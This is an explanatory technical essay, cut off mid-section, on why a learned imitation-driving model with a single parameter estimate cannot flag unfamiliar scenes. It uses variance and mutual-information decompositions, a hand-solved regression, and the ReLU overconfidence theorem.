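# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in learned expert models, and why a single parameter estimate cannot flag unfamiliar scenes

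## What a learned expert model is and the two ways it can be uncertain

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. In the main alternative, reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. This is poorly suited to driving, because trial and error on a public road endangers people and a good reward is hard to specify. *Robust Imitative Planning* (Tigas, Filos et al., 2019) points out that writing down a reward for good driving can be as hard as solving the driving problem itself. Recordings of competent driving are much easier to get.

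A learned expert model is trained by imitation learning on recordings of experts. It takes in a description of a scene and gives the probability of each plan that an expert might carry out there. Such a model can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when experts act differently in the same scene, so the right answer is a spread of plans. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the recordings contain no scene like the current one, so nobody can tell from them what the right answer is. Researchers on safe imitation often argue that a model trained in the usual way can represent aleatoric uncertainty but not epistemic uncertainty.

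### From recordings to a probability model

A learned expert model is trained on a set of pairs, $\mathcal{D} = \{(x^i, y^i)\}_{i=1}^N$. Each $x$ is a scene, meaning everything the model receives as input when it makes a decision, and each $y$ is the trajectory the expert then followed. "Expert" in this literature means whoever or whatever supplied the demonstrations. *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine, 2018) introduced the deep imitative model, which is central to the later argument. Its scenes consist of a lidar scan (laser distance readings, condensed into a 200-by-200 grid), the car's last few positions and the state of the traffic light. Each trajectory is a list of 40 positions on the ground, ten per second for four seconds. The expert was software, the autopilot of the CARLA driving simulator, which drove for about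 25 hours in one simulated town among 100 other vehicles and produced 60,701 training scenes.

The simplest way to use such pairs is behavioural cloning, which maps each scene straight to an action. In its plainest form, a network outputs one trajectory, and training penalises its squared distance from what each driver did. If half the drivers at a junction turn left and half turn right, the network minimises this penalty by outputting the average of the two turns, which may lead into a wall. Rhinehart and colleagues give the choice between left and right at an intersection as their reason for wanting a probabilistic model. Their model is a conditional density, $q(y \mid x; \theta)$, which for any scene $x$ assigns a number to every possible trajectory $y$, high where an expert would probably go and low elsewhere. The parameters $\theta$ are the many numbers inside a neural network that training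 adjusts.

Training usually means maximum likelihood, which Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, write as

$$\theta_{\text{MLE}} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log q(y \mid x; \theta)\big].$$

The model assigns a density to what the expert did in each recorded scene. Training searches for the $\theta$ that maximizes the average logarithm of this density over the recordings, and returns that one setting. Because the average includes only recorded scenes, absurd outputs for a kind of scene absent from $\mathcal{D}$ do not lower it.

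### Steps, spreads and goals

A density over whole trajectories sounds unwieldy, since 40 positions in two dimensions make 80 numbers. The deep imitative model gets around this by building the trajectory one step at a time. In the version of Filos and colleagues,

$$q(y \mid x; \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}\big(s_t;\ \mu(y_{<t}, x; \theta),\ \Sigma(y_{<t}, x; \theta)\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the position at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the path up to that point. At every step the network outputs a mean $\mu$, its best guess for the next position, and a covariance $\Sigma$, which sets how far and in which directions the position may scatter around the guess. Rhinehart and colleagues write the same idea as a recipe for generating a path:

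$$s_t = 2s_{t-1} - s_{t-2} + m_t + \sigma_t z_t.$$

The first two terms keep the car moving at its current velocity. The network computes the correction $m_t$ and the spread $\sigma_t$ from the scene and the path so far, and $z_t$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise.

A chain of Gaussians can represent a choice between left and right, even though each Gaussian has a single peak, because each sampled step becomes part of the input to the next. A small random lean to the left in the early steps shifts the next step's mean further left, and a lean to the right shifts it further right. Over 40 steps the sampled paths can separate into two groups.

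So far the model only imitates. To get the car to a particular place, the planner needs a goal $\mathcal{G}$, typically a waypoint from a navigation system. Bayes' rule gives the log-probability of a plan, given that it reaches the goal, as $\log q(y \mid x;\theta) + \log p(\mathcal{G} \mid y)$ minus a term that is the same for every plan. Dropping that last term leaves the planning rule:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y}\ \big[\log q(y \mid x; \theta) + \log p(\mathcal{G} \mid y)\big].$$

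The first part, the imitation prior, scores how expert-like the plan is. The second, the goal likelihood, scores how well the plan reaches the goal. It is often a Gaussian of width $\epsilon$ around the target, so the score falls with the squared distance between the plan's endpoint and the target. The planner starts from a random trajectory and adjusts it by gradient ascent until the sum of the two scores stops improving. A simple feedback controller then turns the final plan into steering, throttle and brake.

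Over roughly 8,000 planning rounds, Rhinehart and colleagues recorded an average of about 104 for the imitation term and −4 for the goal term. (The imitation term is a log-density under $q$, which, unlike a log-probability, can be positive.) They interpreted this as the imitation term mostly dominating, though a term's size is only a loose guide to how much it affects the choice between plans. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which they placed all the waypoints on the wrong side of the road and loosened $\epsilon$. In the training town, the car still completed all ten runs, with 0.34% of the driving in the wrong lane. In a second town, it completed seven of ten. The expert model can therefore outweigh a bad instruction, which is useful as long as the model is right about the scene.

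The same score can also screen plans. On 1,650 held-out scenes, the researchers had the model plan towards places the expert had actually gone and towards points shifted 2.5 metres off the road. They flagged a plan as unreliable if its score fell below a threshold set on separate data. With equal numbers of good and bad targets, the check caught 97.5% of the bad plans, and 90.2% of its alarms were correct. This is a good result for a model with a single parameter setting. However, the experiment varied the goals rather than the kind of scene, so it doesn't show whether the scores are still meaningful in kinds of scene that the training data never covered.

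### A junction and a roundabout

Suppose a model is trained in a town with many junctions and no roundabouts, like the CARLA town that Tigas and colleagues used. At one junction in the training data, half the recorded drivers turned left and half turned right, and nothing in the inputs distinguishes the two groups. A good model gives each turn a probability of one half, and ten thousand more recordings would not change that. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the spread of expert behaviour that would remain, given the same inputs, even if one knew its true distribution.

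Now the car arrives at its first roundabout. The recordings contain no examples of what an expert does here. One parameter setting that fits all the junctions well might predict a path straight across the central island, while another that fits them equally well might follow the kerb and go round by luck. The data give no reason to prefer either. This is epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty about which model of the expert is right. A modest number of roundabout recordings would remove most of it, while another million junctions would probably reduce it very little. Even with the roundabout recordings, some uncertainty will remain because drivers leave by different exits, and this part is aleatoric.

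Both kinds can be present in the same scene. If the data contain ten drivers at the junction, five of whom went left, the true share of left-turners could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 80%. With ten thousand drivers and the same even split, the plausible range narrows to within about one percentage point of 50%. The extra data remove almost all the uncertainty about the share, but the next driver's turn is as hard to predict as before.

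The words "given the same inputs" matter in the definition because adding an input can reduce the uncertainty. OATML's *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), a plain-language account from the Oxford group behind the paper of the same name, notes that the choice at a junction is no longer uncertain once the decision maker has a destination. Similarly, the trajectory model that Rhinehart and colleagues built on had no traffic-light input, so its inputs could be the same for a car waiting at a red light and one about to leave on green. When they added the traffic-light signal, the model became better at stopping on red and at moving off again. Part of the spread had come from the missing input. Such cases are one source of later disputes over the definitions.

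*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the distinction by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may answer fifty-fifty to both, but a dictionary would settle only the second. The paper also borrows the example of a weather forecaster who is very sure that the chance of rain is 50% on one day, but whose estimate of 20% on another day is based on hardly any data. The 20% forecast looks more decisive but has less evidence behind it. Similarly, a driving model at its first roundabout could assign 95% probability to one plan, and the percentage alone would not show how little evidence supports it.

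### Point estimates, priors and posteriors

A point estimate is a single parameter setting chosen by training. Maximum likelihood estimation produces one, and so does a common variant called maximum a posteriori estimation. The variant also accounts for how plausible each setting seemed before training, and keeps the most probable one.

The Bayesian alternative keeps many settings in play. It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over parameter settings before any data arrive, and updates it to a posterior:

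$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \ \propto\ p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} q(y^i \mid x^i; \theta).$$

Parameter settings that explain the recordings well gain weight in the posterior, and the rest lose it. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe the posterior as capturing "the set of plausible model parameters, given the data". In the running example, that set includes a setting with which the model drives across the island and one with which it goes round. The two settings give nearly the same answer at the familiar junction but differ at the roundabout. Their disagreement is a measurable sign of epistemic uncertainty (information theory can make the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty exact). A point estimate keeps only one of the two settings, so the disagreement is lost.

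Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of realistic size, so researchers approximate it, often by training several networks separately on the same task and treating their parameters as samples of plausible settings.

An unfamiliar scene is an input unlike those in the training data. Papers usually call it out-of-distribution. Some scenes are more unfamiliar than others. Tigas and colleagues count as novel both the street layouts of four other simulated towns and roundabouts, which are a much more drastic change.

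### Where the two terms come from

The distinction is much older than machine learning. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, cite the philosopher Ian Hacking in tracing it to the beginning of probability theory. Pascal and Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, a problem about outcomes that vary from one run to the next. Soon afterwards, Pascal framed belief in God as a wager on something that is either true or false, where the uncertainty comes entirely from missing knowledge. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* also places the distinction at the start of the subject, and holds that it was blurred by the later prominence of probability theory. On the Bayesian view, a single probability distribution can represent uncertainty from either source.

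People treat the two sources of uncertainty differently. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people strongly prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they pick. The first urn is like the junction, and the second is closer to the roundabout, although Fox and Ulkumen observe that a draw from the second urn involves both kinds of uncertainty.

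Engineers gave the terms their working definitions, particularly in nuclear risk analysis. *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, 2012), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report, cites NUREG-1150, a set of reactor risk studies that modelled the two kinds systematically. Its standard example is a component with some probability $p$ of failing when called on. In a large population of equivalent components, a fraction $p$ would fail, and that variation is aleatory (the engineers' spelling of aleatoric). Uncertainty about a fixed physical quantity in the model is epistemic. The report's calculations use two nested loops, an outer one that draws the unknown quantities and an inner one that draws the random outcomes. A posterior over learned expert models has the same structure, with parameter settings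 in the outer loop and trajectories in the inner one.

Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, use a small calculation to show what an analysis misses without the outer loop. A structure's strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and its load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If those four figures are exactly right, the probability of failure is about 0.27%. If engineers estimated them from limited data, the failure probability is also uncertain, and 0.27% is only one of its possible values. Unwin and colleagues concede that the border between the two kinds of uncertainty was never quite sharp in this field. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) takes a pragmatic approach, classing an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining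 the model, and as aleatory if not.

Machine learning adopted the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" late. Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace an explicit use to 2014 work on medical decisions, and credit Kendall and Gal with bringing the terms into deep learning. Kendall and Gal represented aleatoric uncertainty as a distribution over the model's outputs and epistemic uncertainty as a distribution over its weights. They thought aleatoric uncertainty was more useful to model when data are plentiful, because more data remove most of the epistemic uncertainty, but they warned that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs from outside the data. They also concluded that a network that predicts a mean and a variance for each input, but keeps a single value of its parameters, does not capture epistemic uncertainty. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision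 (2019)* makes the same statement about a Gaussian network trained by maximum likelihood.

### The claim of 2019

A deep imitative model is a chain of such Gaussian predictions, so the warning applies to driving with little change, and Tigas and colleagues made that connection. They write that the model captures the randomness in expert behaviour, such as whether the expert turns left or right at an intersection, but not the uncertainty in its own density estimate. With only a point estimate of the parameters, it is "oblivious to whether it is currently operating in unfamiliar scenes". They add that in an unfamiliar scene, the network that supplies the means and spreads may fail to generalise, which leaves the density undetermined. The planner still maximises that density and can steer confidently into a crash. Filos and colleagues made the same criticism a year later, also using the word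 "oblivious".

The claim that a single parameter estimate cannot flag unfamiliar scenes can be read narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading is that a density with one fixed $\theta$ contains no term for doubt about $\theta$, which follows almost directly from the definitions. The broad reading is much stronger. It says that nothing anyone could compute from the trained network would differ between a familiar scene and an unfamiliar one, including the width of its predicted spreads, the score of its best plan, and the activity of its inner layers. This is a claim about how particular networks behave, so it does not follow from the definitions. It would be false, for example, for a network that had never seen a roundabout but whose predicted spreads happened to widen at every one, even though that network would still have no term for doubt about $\theta$.

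## Theory: why a single parameter setting reports no model uncertainty

The narrow claim, that a density with one fixed $\theta$ contains no term for doubt about $\theta$, takes only a few lines to prove. The proof starts from the prediction a Bayesian would make by averaging over every plausible setting:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int q(y \mid x; \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta.$$

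Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, call this the Bayesian model average and note that it is uncontroversial because it follows from the sum and product rules of probability. The average mixes the epistemic uncertainty about $\theta$ with the aleatoric spread of plans under each setting. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived two ways to separate them, one using variance and the other entropy.

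### Splitting the variance and the entropy

Let $y$ be a single number, such as the car's sideways position two seconds ahead, and let $m(\theta)$ and $v(\theta)$ be its mean and variance under setting $\theta$. Under that setting, the expected value of $y^2$ is $v(\theta) + m(\theta)^2$. Averaging this over the posterior and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

$$\operatorname{Var}[y \mid x, \mathcal{D}] = \mathbb{E}_\theta[v(\theta)] + \mathbb{E}_\theta[m(\theta)^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[m(\theta)]\big)^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[v(\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta[m(\theta)]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

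The aleatoric term is the average of the variances that the individual settings predict. The epistemic term is the variance of the means they predict, so it grows as the settings disagree more about where the car will be. By the law of total variance, the two terms add up to the total predictive variance. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) shows that this also holds for whole trajectories, with covariance matrices in place of variances.

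Entropy is better suited to outcomes like left and right, which have no natural scale. For probabilities $p(y)$ it is $H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, with an integral replacing the sum when $y$ is continuous. With a finite number of outcomes, it is zero when one of them is certain and largest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Write $q_\theta$ for the prediction of one setting and $\bar p$ for the averaged prediction. Because $\bar p$ is the average of the $q_\theta$, its entropy equals $-\mathbb{E}_\theta \sum_y q_\theta(y) \log \bar p(y)$. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual settings, which is the aleatoric part, leaves

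$$H[\bar p] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H[q_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_\theta \sum_y q_\theta(y) \log \frac{q_\theta(y)}{\bar p(y)} = I(y; \theta \mid x, \mathcal{D}).$$

The sum over $y$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Its average over the posterior, $I$, is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters. $I$ is the epistemic part of the uncertainty and measures how far a typical setting's prediction is from the averaged prediction.

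Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also how much seeing the expert's actual choice would, on average, reduce the entropy of the posterior over $\theta$. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used this symmetry to choose the unlabelled examples from which a model would learn the most, because entropy is usually intractable to compute over many parameters but easy to compute over a few outcomes. They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it picks inputs where the averaged prediction is uncertain although each parameter setting alone is confident. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) identifies this mutual information with expected information gain in experimental design and with the query-by-committee criterion.

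The variance split and the mutual information split don't always agree. Suppose a crate lies in the lane, and two equally plausible settings give different predictions of what experts do. Under the first, half the drivers pass one metre to the left of the crate's centre and the other half pass one metre to the right. Under the second, three quarters drive straight over it, one eighth swerve two metres left and one eighth swerve two metres right. Both settings give a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the epistemic variance is zero. But the mutual information is $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, the most that two equally weighted settings can produce, because watching a single driver would reveal which setting was right. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) finds that the variance split loosely tracks mutual information when each setting's prediction is close to a Gaussian of roughly constant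 width, and that the two diverge when predictions have several peaks. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) also prefers mutual information because it is sensitive to the whole shape of each prediction. The distribution of expert driving often has several peaks, so the choice of measure matters here.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy split on small problems where they knew the right answer. In one, the noise varied along a curve, and 750 training inputs fell mostly into three clusters. The epistemic term was high in the gaps between the clusters, while the total uncertainty did not distinguish them from other regions. The researchers then used each quantity to choose new training points over 150 rounds. Choosing by the epistemic term gave a better average test log-likelihood (−1.79) than choosing by the total (−1.92). On a second problem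 with more complicated noise, the figures were 1.18 and 0.57. On a third, where both quantities rose in the same places, both methods performed about equally well.

### One setting, no disagreement

Wilson and Izmailov treat ordinary training as Bayesian inference with a very crude posterior, $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \delta(\theta - \hat\theta)$, a spike that puts all the probability on the trained setting $\hat\theta$. Substituting the spike into the two identities gives

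$$\operatorname{Var}[y \mid x] = v(\hat\theta) + 0, \qquad H[y \mid x] = H[q_{\hat\theta}] + 0.$$

The variance of the means is zero because there is only one mean. The mutual information is zero because the averaged prediction and the single setting's prediction are the same distribution, so every logarithm in the sum is $\log 1$. Neither result depends on $x$, so the epistemic term is zero for every input, including the junction, the roundabout, and a scene where the lidar returns pure noise.

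A maximum a posteriori estimate also leaves out model uncertainty, because it keeps only the location of the posterior's peak. The prior can change which parameter setting is chosen, but it has no other effect on the prediction. With a flat prior, the chosen setting is the same as the maximum likelihood estimate.

The result also holds for the disagreement measure that Filos and colleagues use, the variance over the posterior of a given plan's score $\log q(y \mid x; \theta)$. With a single parameter setting, this variance is zero. In their framework, the original deep imitative model is the special case in which the planner uses only one $\theta$.

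Model uncertainty is zero for every input because the posterior is represented by a single point, so the zero is not evidence that the model is right. Wilson and Izmailov note that a point may be a reasonable approximation if the posterior is sharply peaked and predictions barely change across the peak. They argue that neural networks are usually far from this case, because the data leave their parameters badly underdetermined and many different settings fit about equally well.

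Uncertainty about parameters matters only where it changes predictions. Swapping two hidden units in a network, together with their connections, gives a different $\theta$ but the same output for every scene. A posterior spread over such pairs would be wide but would add nothing to either epistemic term. Replacing the posterior with a spike may therefore discard almost no epistemic uncertainty at the familiar junction but a great deal at the roundabout.

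### A line through the origin

A regression small enough to solve by hand shows the size of the loss. The model is $y = wx + \varepsilon$, a straight line through the origin with unknown slope $w$ and noise $\varepsilon$ of known variance 1. There are ten training points, each at $x = 1$ or $x = -1$, and a flat prior makes every slope equally plausible at the start. Apart from constants, the log-posterior is

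$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_i x_i^2\Big)(w - \hat w)^2 + \text{const}, \qquad \hat w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

This is a Gaussian centred on $\hat w$ with variance $1/\sum_i x_i^2$, which is 1/10. At a new input $x$, the noise contributes a variance of 1 whatever the slope. The uncertain slope contributes $x^2$ times its own variance, so

$$\operatorname{Var}[y \mid x, \mathcal{D}] = \underbrace{1}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{x^2/10}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

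The predictive variance is 1.1 at $x = 1$ and 11 at $x = 10$. The point estimate keeps $\hat w$ and drops the uncertainty about it, so it gives a variance of 1 at both. Because the noise is the same everywhere, the point estimate drops the only part of the variance that depends on $x$. The mutual information is $\tfrac12 \log(1 + x^2/10)$, which rises from 0.05 nats at $x = 1$ to 1.20 nats at $x = 10$.

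Someone who trusted the point estimate would give $\hat w x \pm 1.96$ as a 95% range. Over many repetitions of the whole experiment, that range would contain the outcome about 94% of the time at $x = 1$ and about 45% at $x = 10$. The two ranges have the same width, so a reader cannot tell from the output that only the first is close to a true 95% range.

Adding an informative prior leads to the same conclusion. If the slope has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the maximum a posteriori estimate is one eleventh closer to zero than $\hat w$. At $x = 10$, the full posterior now gives a predictive variance of about 10.1, while the point estimate still gives 1.

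With 100 training points at the same two inputs, the slope's variance shrinks to 1/100, and the predictive variance at $x = 10$ falls from 11 to 2. The point estimate still gives the same variance as before, but that variance is now much closer to correct, and its 95% range would contain the outcome about 83% of the time. In general, as data accumulate, the posterior collapses and the Bayesian average converges to the maximum likelihood solution (*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, 2020).

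The extra 90 points are all far from $x = 10$, and they help there only because the model assumes a straight line, which ties the value at 10 to the value at 1. A large network makes no such rigid assumption, so it may learn little about roundabouts from another million junctions. If the true relation curves upward beyond $x = 1$, the straight-line assumption is false and even the Bayesian figure of 2 is too small.

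Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into the gap between the fitted model and the best model in the chosen family, and the gap between that best model and the truth. A posterior over $\theta$ covers only the first gap, so the epistemic term can understate the full epistemic uncertainty even when it is calculated exactly.

### Four models at a junction

To illustrate the entropy split, suppose there are two outcomes, left and right, and four equally weighted models stand in for the posterior. At the familiar junction, where drivers divide evenly, all four models give each outcome a probability of 50%. At an unfamiliar junction, two models give left a probability of 99% and the other two give right 99%.

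| | Familiar junction | Unfamiliar junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of left under each model | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Average probability of left | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy of the models (aleatoric) | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0 | 0.637 |

The averaged prediction is the same in both scenes, so its entropy cannot distinguish them. The scenes differ only in the four individual predictions. At the familiar junction, all the entropy is present in each model's own prediction, while at the unfamiliar one, 92% of it comes from disagreement between the models.

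Any one of the four models, used alone, has an entropy of 0.693 at the familiar junction and 0.056 at the unfamiliar one. Its predictions are therefore more confident in the scene where the data support them less. An alarm set to go off at high entropy would sound at the familiar junction but not at the unfamiliar one. Real networks need not behave this badly, but good training does not rule it out, since all four models could fit the recordings well.

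Splitting the variance leads to a similar result if left counts as 1 and right as 0. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) gives the formula for such binary outcomes. The total variance is 0.25 in both scenes. The epistemic part is zero at the familiar junction and $0.49^2 = 0.240$, or 96% of the total, at the unfamiliar one.

The aleatoric figure of 0.056 at the unfamiliar junction is the average entropy of four guesses, and experts there might divide evenly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that, with finite data, average entropy and mutual information are only estimates and can be far off. Average entropy estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and mutual information estimates the uncertainty that the unlimited data would remove.

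Suppose nobody has yet observed a driver at a junction, and every share of left-turners from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. The total entropy is 0.693 nats, the average entropy over the possible shares is 0.5, and the mutual information is 0.193. Unlimited data would remove all 0.693 nats if every driver turns left, but none if drivers divide evenly. The 0.193 is the average reduction over all possible shares, weighted by the prior, and may be well off for this junction. This is a good reason to be careful with the size of a positive epistemic term, but it doesn't justify relying on a point estimate, whose epistemic term is zero whatever the drivers do.

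### Rare scenes

One might still expect a density model to reveal an unfamiliar scene by giving it a low density. The learned expert model cannot do so, because its density is over plans. For every scene $x$ and every setting $\theta$,

$$\int q(y \mid x; \theta)\, dy = 1.$$

The total probability over plans is one both at a junction with ten thousand recordings and at a roundabout with none. The joint distribution of scenes and plans is $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ describes how often a scene occurs, and the model estimates only $p(y \mid x)$. Common scenes have more influence on $\theta$ during training because they enter the average log-likelihood more often, but the trained model has no output that corresponds to $p(x)$.

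Tigas and colleagues are a little loose when they illustrate what conventional density models capture with the question "what's the frequency of times I ended up in this state?" That question is about $p(x)$, so we could answer it with a density over scenes but not with $q(y \mid x; \theta)$.

A low score for a plan shows only that the model assigns more probability to other plans in the same scene. The best plan's score doesn't show how rare the scene is either, because it depends mainly on how narrow the predicted spreads are. For a path that follows the deep imitative model's predicted mean at all 40 steps, halving every standard deviation raises the log-score by $80 \log 2$, or about 55, which is large compared with the average imitation score of about 104 that Rhinehart and colleagues recorded. A network whose spreads happened to be narrow at roundabouts would give its best plan there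 a very high score.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that $p(y \mid x)$ is defined as $p(x, y)/p(x)$, so it becomes zero divided by zero for a scene that the training distribution could never produce, where $p(x) = 0$. The training distribution then gives the network no correct answer to approximate, but the network still outputs a normalised density. They therefore treat aleatoric uncertainty as meaningful only for inputs that the training distribution could have produced.

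Knowing $p(x)$ would not be enough to determine epistemic uncertainty, which is not always highest where data are rarest. In the regression, no training point lies at $x = 0$, yet the epistemic variance there is zero because every line in the family passes through the origin. Depeweg and colleagues found a less artificial case in wet-chicken, a simulated system where an agent moves around a square and returns to the bottom edge whenever it crosses the top one. The data were scarcest in the bottom right corner, but the epistemic term was highest in the top right. They explained that the sudden return makes motion near the top edge harder to learn, so the model needs more data there.

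### How far the proof reaches

The proof shows that no part of the spread of the predictive distribution $q(y \mid x; \hat\theta)$ represents uncertainty about $\hat\theta$. It does not cover other quantities that could be computed from the network, so it leaves open the broader claim that a single parameter estimate cannot flag unfamiliar scenes.

The regression is a counterexample, because the fitted line and a summary of its training inputs are enough for a correct warning, even though the line's own predictive distribution contains none. The derivative of the prediction $\hat w x$ with respect to the slope is $x$, which is 1 at the familiar input and 10 at the unfamiliar one. Squaring it and dividing by $\sum_i x_i^2$, which can be calculated from the training inputs, gives $x^2/10$, exactly the epistemic variance that the point estimate left out. Gradients in a deep network are much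 harder to interpret, but the proof gives no reason to think they are useless.

A network's internal features can also be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues trained an image classifier in the usual way, but with a constraint that keeps its features sensitive to differences between inputs. They then fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class of training image and flagged new images whose features had low density. This feature density is an estimate of how common an input is, which a conditional density does not provide. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar case above a random familiar one, with 50% equivalent to guessing. With small photographs of animals and vehicles as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, the single network reached 97.9%, and mutual information from an ensemble of five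 networks reached 97.2%. The constraint seems to matter, since familiar and unfamiliar images had overlapping feature densities in two older network designs without it.

Even the predictive distribution can help detect unfamiliar inputs in practice. In the same experiment, the entropy of an ordinary classifier's output scored 94.4%, far better than guessing, although none of that entropy represents doubt about the parameters. But the researchers also found that equally trained networks could produce low, high or intermediate entropy for the same unfamiliar input. A detector that does well on average may still miss a particular unfamiliar scene, and retraining the network may change which scenes it misses.

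The proof also assumes that the network outputs an ordinary distribution over outcomes. Some methods train a single network to output a distribution over such distributions, so one parameter setting does produce an epistemic term. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, included two of these "evidential" methods in a benchmark on a large collection of everyday photographs, and both were among the worst at detecting images very unlike the training set. An ordinary single network was highly competitive with more elaborate methods at another task, choosing which familiar test images to leave unanswered, but a deep ensemble clearly beat it at detecting the very different images.

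## Theory: why the output for an unfamiliar scene is often confident

In practice, a network with no term for model uncertainty often makes confident predictions in unfamiliar scenes, partly because of how common networks extrapolate. It could instead predict wide spreads or nearly even odds in these scenes.

### Straight lines beyond the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved a result about ReLU networks, one of the most widely used types. Each unit in such a network adds up its weighted inputs. If the total is negative, the unit is off and outputs zero; otherwise, it is on and outputs the total. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so the network divides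 the input space into finitely many regions and is affine on each.

Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. With finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the network's raw score for class $k$, called a logit, is

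$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others at a constant rate. The network turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by the total, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, starting from zero. At distance 2 the gap is 1, and the leading class has a probability of 73%. At distance 20 the gap is 10 and the probability is 99.995%, even if there are no training examples nearby.

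The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ in the same region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement for a normally trained network. It also requires that inputs can grow without limit. The result holds for almost every direction but not all, because the two leading classes can tie in exceptional directions.

Softening the probabilities afterwards does not help. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides every logit by a constant. If the constant is 2, the probability in the example still reaches 99.995%, but at distance 40 instead of 20.

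A single parameter setting is not enough to produce this kind of overconfidence, which depends on the architecture too. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose output depends on the distance to stored training points, gives nearly equal probabilities far from all of them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) notes that layer normalisation, which rescales a network's activations separately for each input, blocks the effect by keeping the logits bounded, although bounded logits can still give a very high probability.

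### From classes to trajectories

The theorem would apply directly to a ReLU network that used a softmax to choose from a fixed set of manoeuvres. A deep imitative model instead outputs a mean and a spread for the next position at every step. The argument below about such models uses the same geometry but is not part of the published theorem.

Suppose ReLU layers feed two output layers, or heads, one for the mean and one for the spread. Far enough along a ray, both raw outputs change linearly with the distance $r$. The predicted mean therefore changes at a constant rate, even if that takes it off the road. The spread must be positive, so a designer might pass its raw output through an exponential, giving $\sigma(r) = e^{c + dr}$. If $d$ is negative, the spread shrinks towards zero, and if $d$ is positive, it grows without limit. With a spread of one metre at $r = 0$ and $d = \pm 0.1$, the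 spread at $r = 20$ is either 14 centimetres or 7.4 metres.

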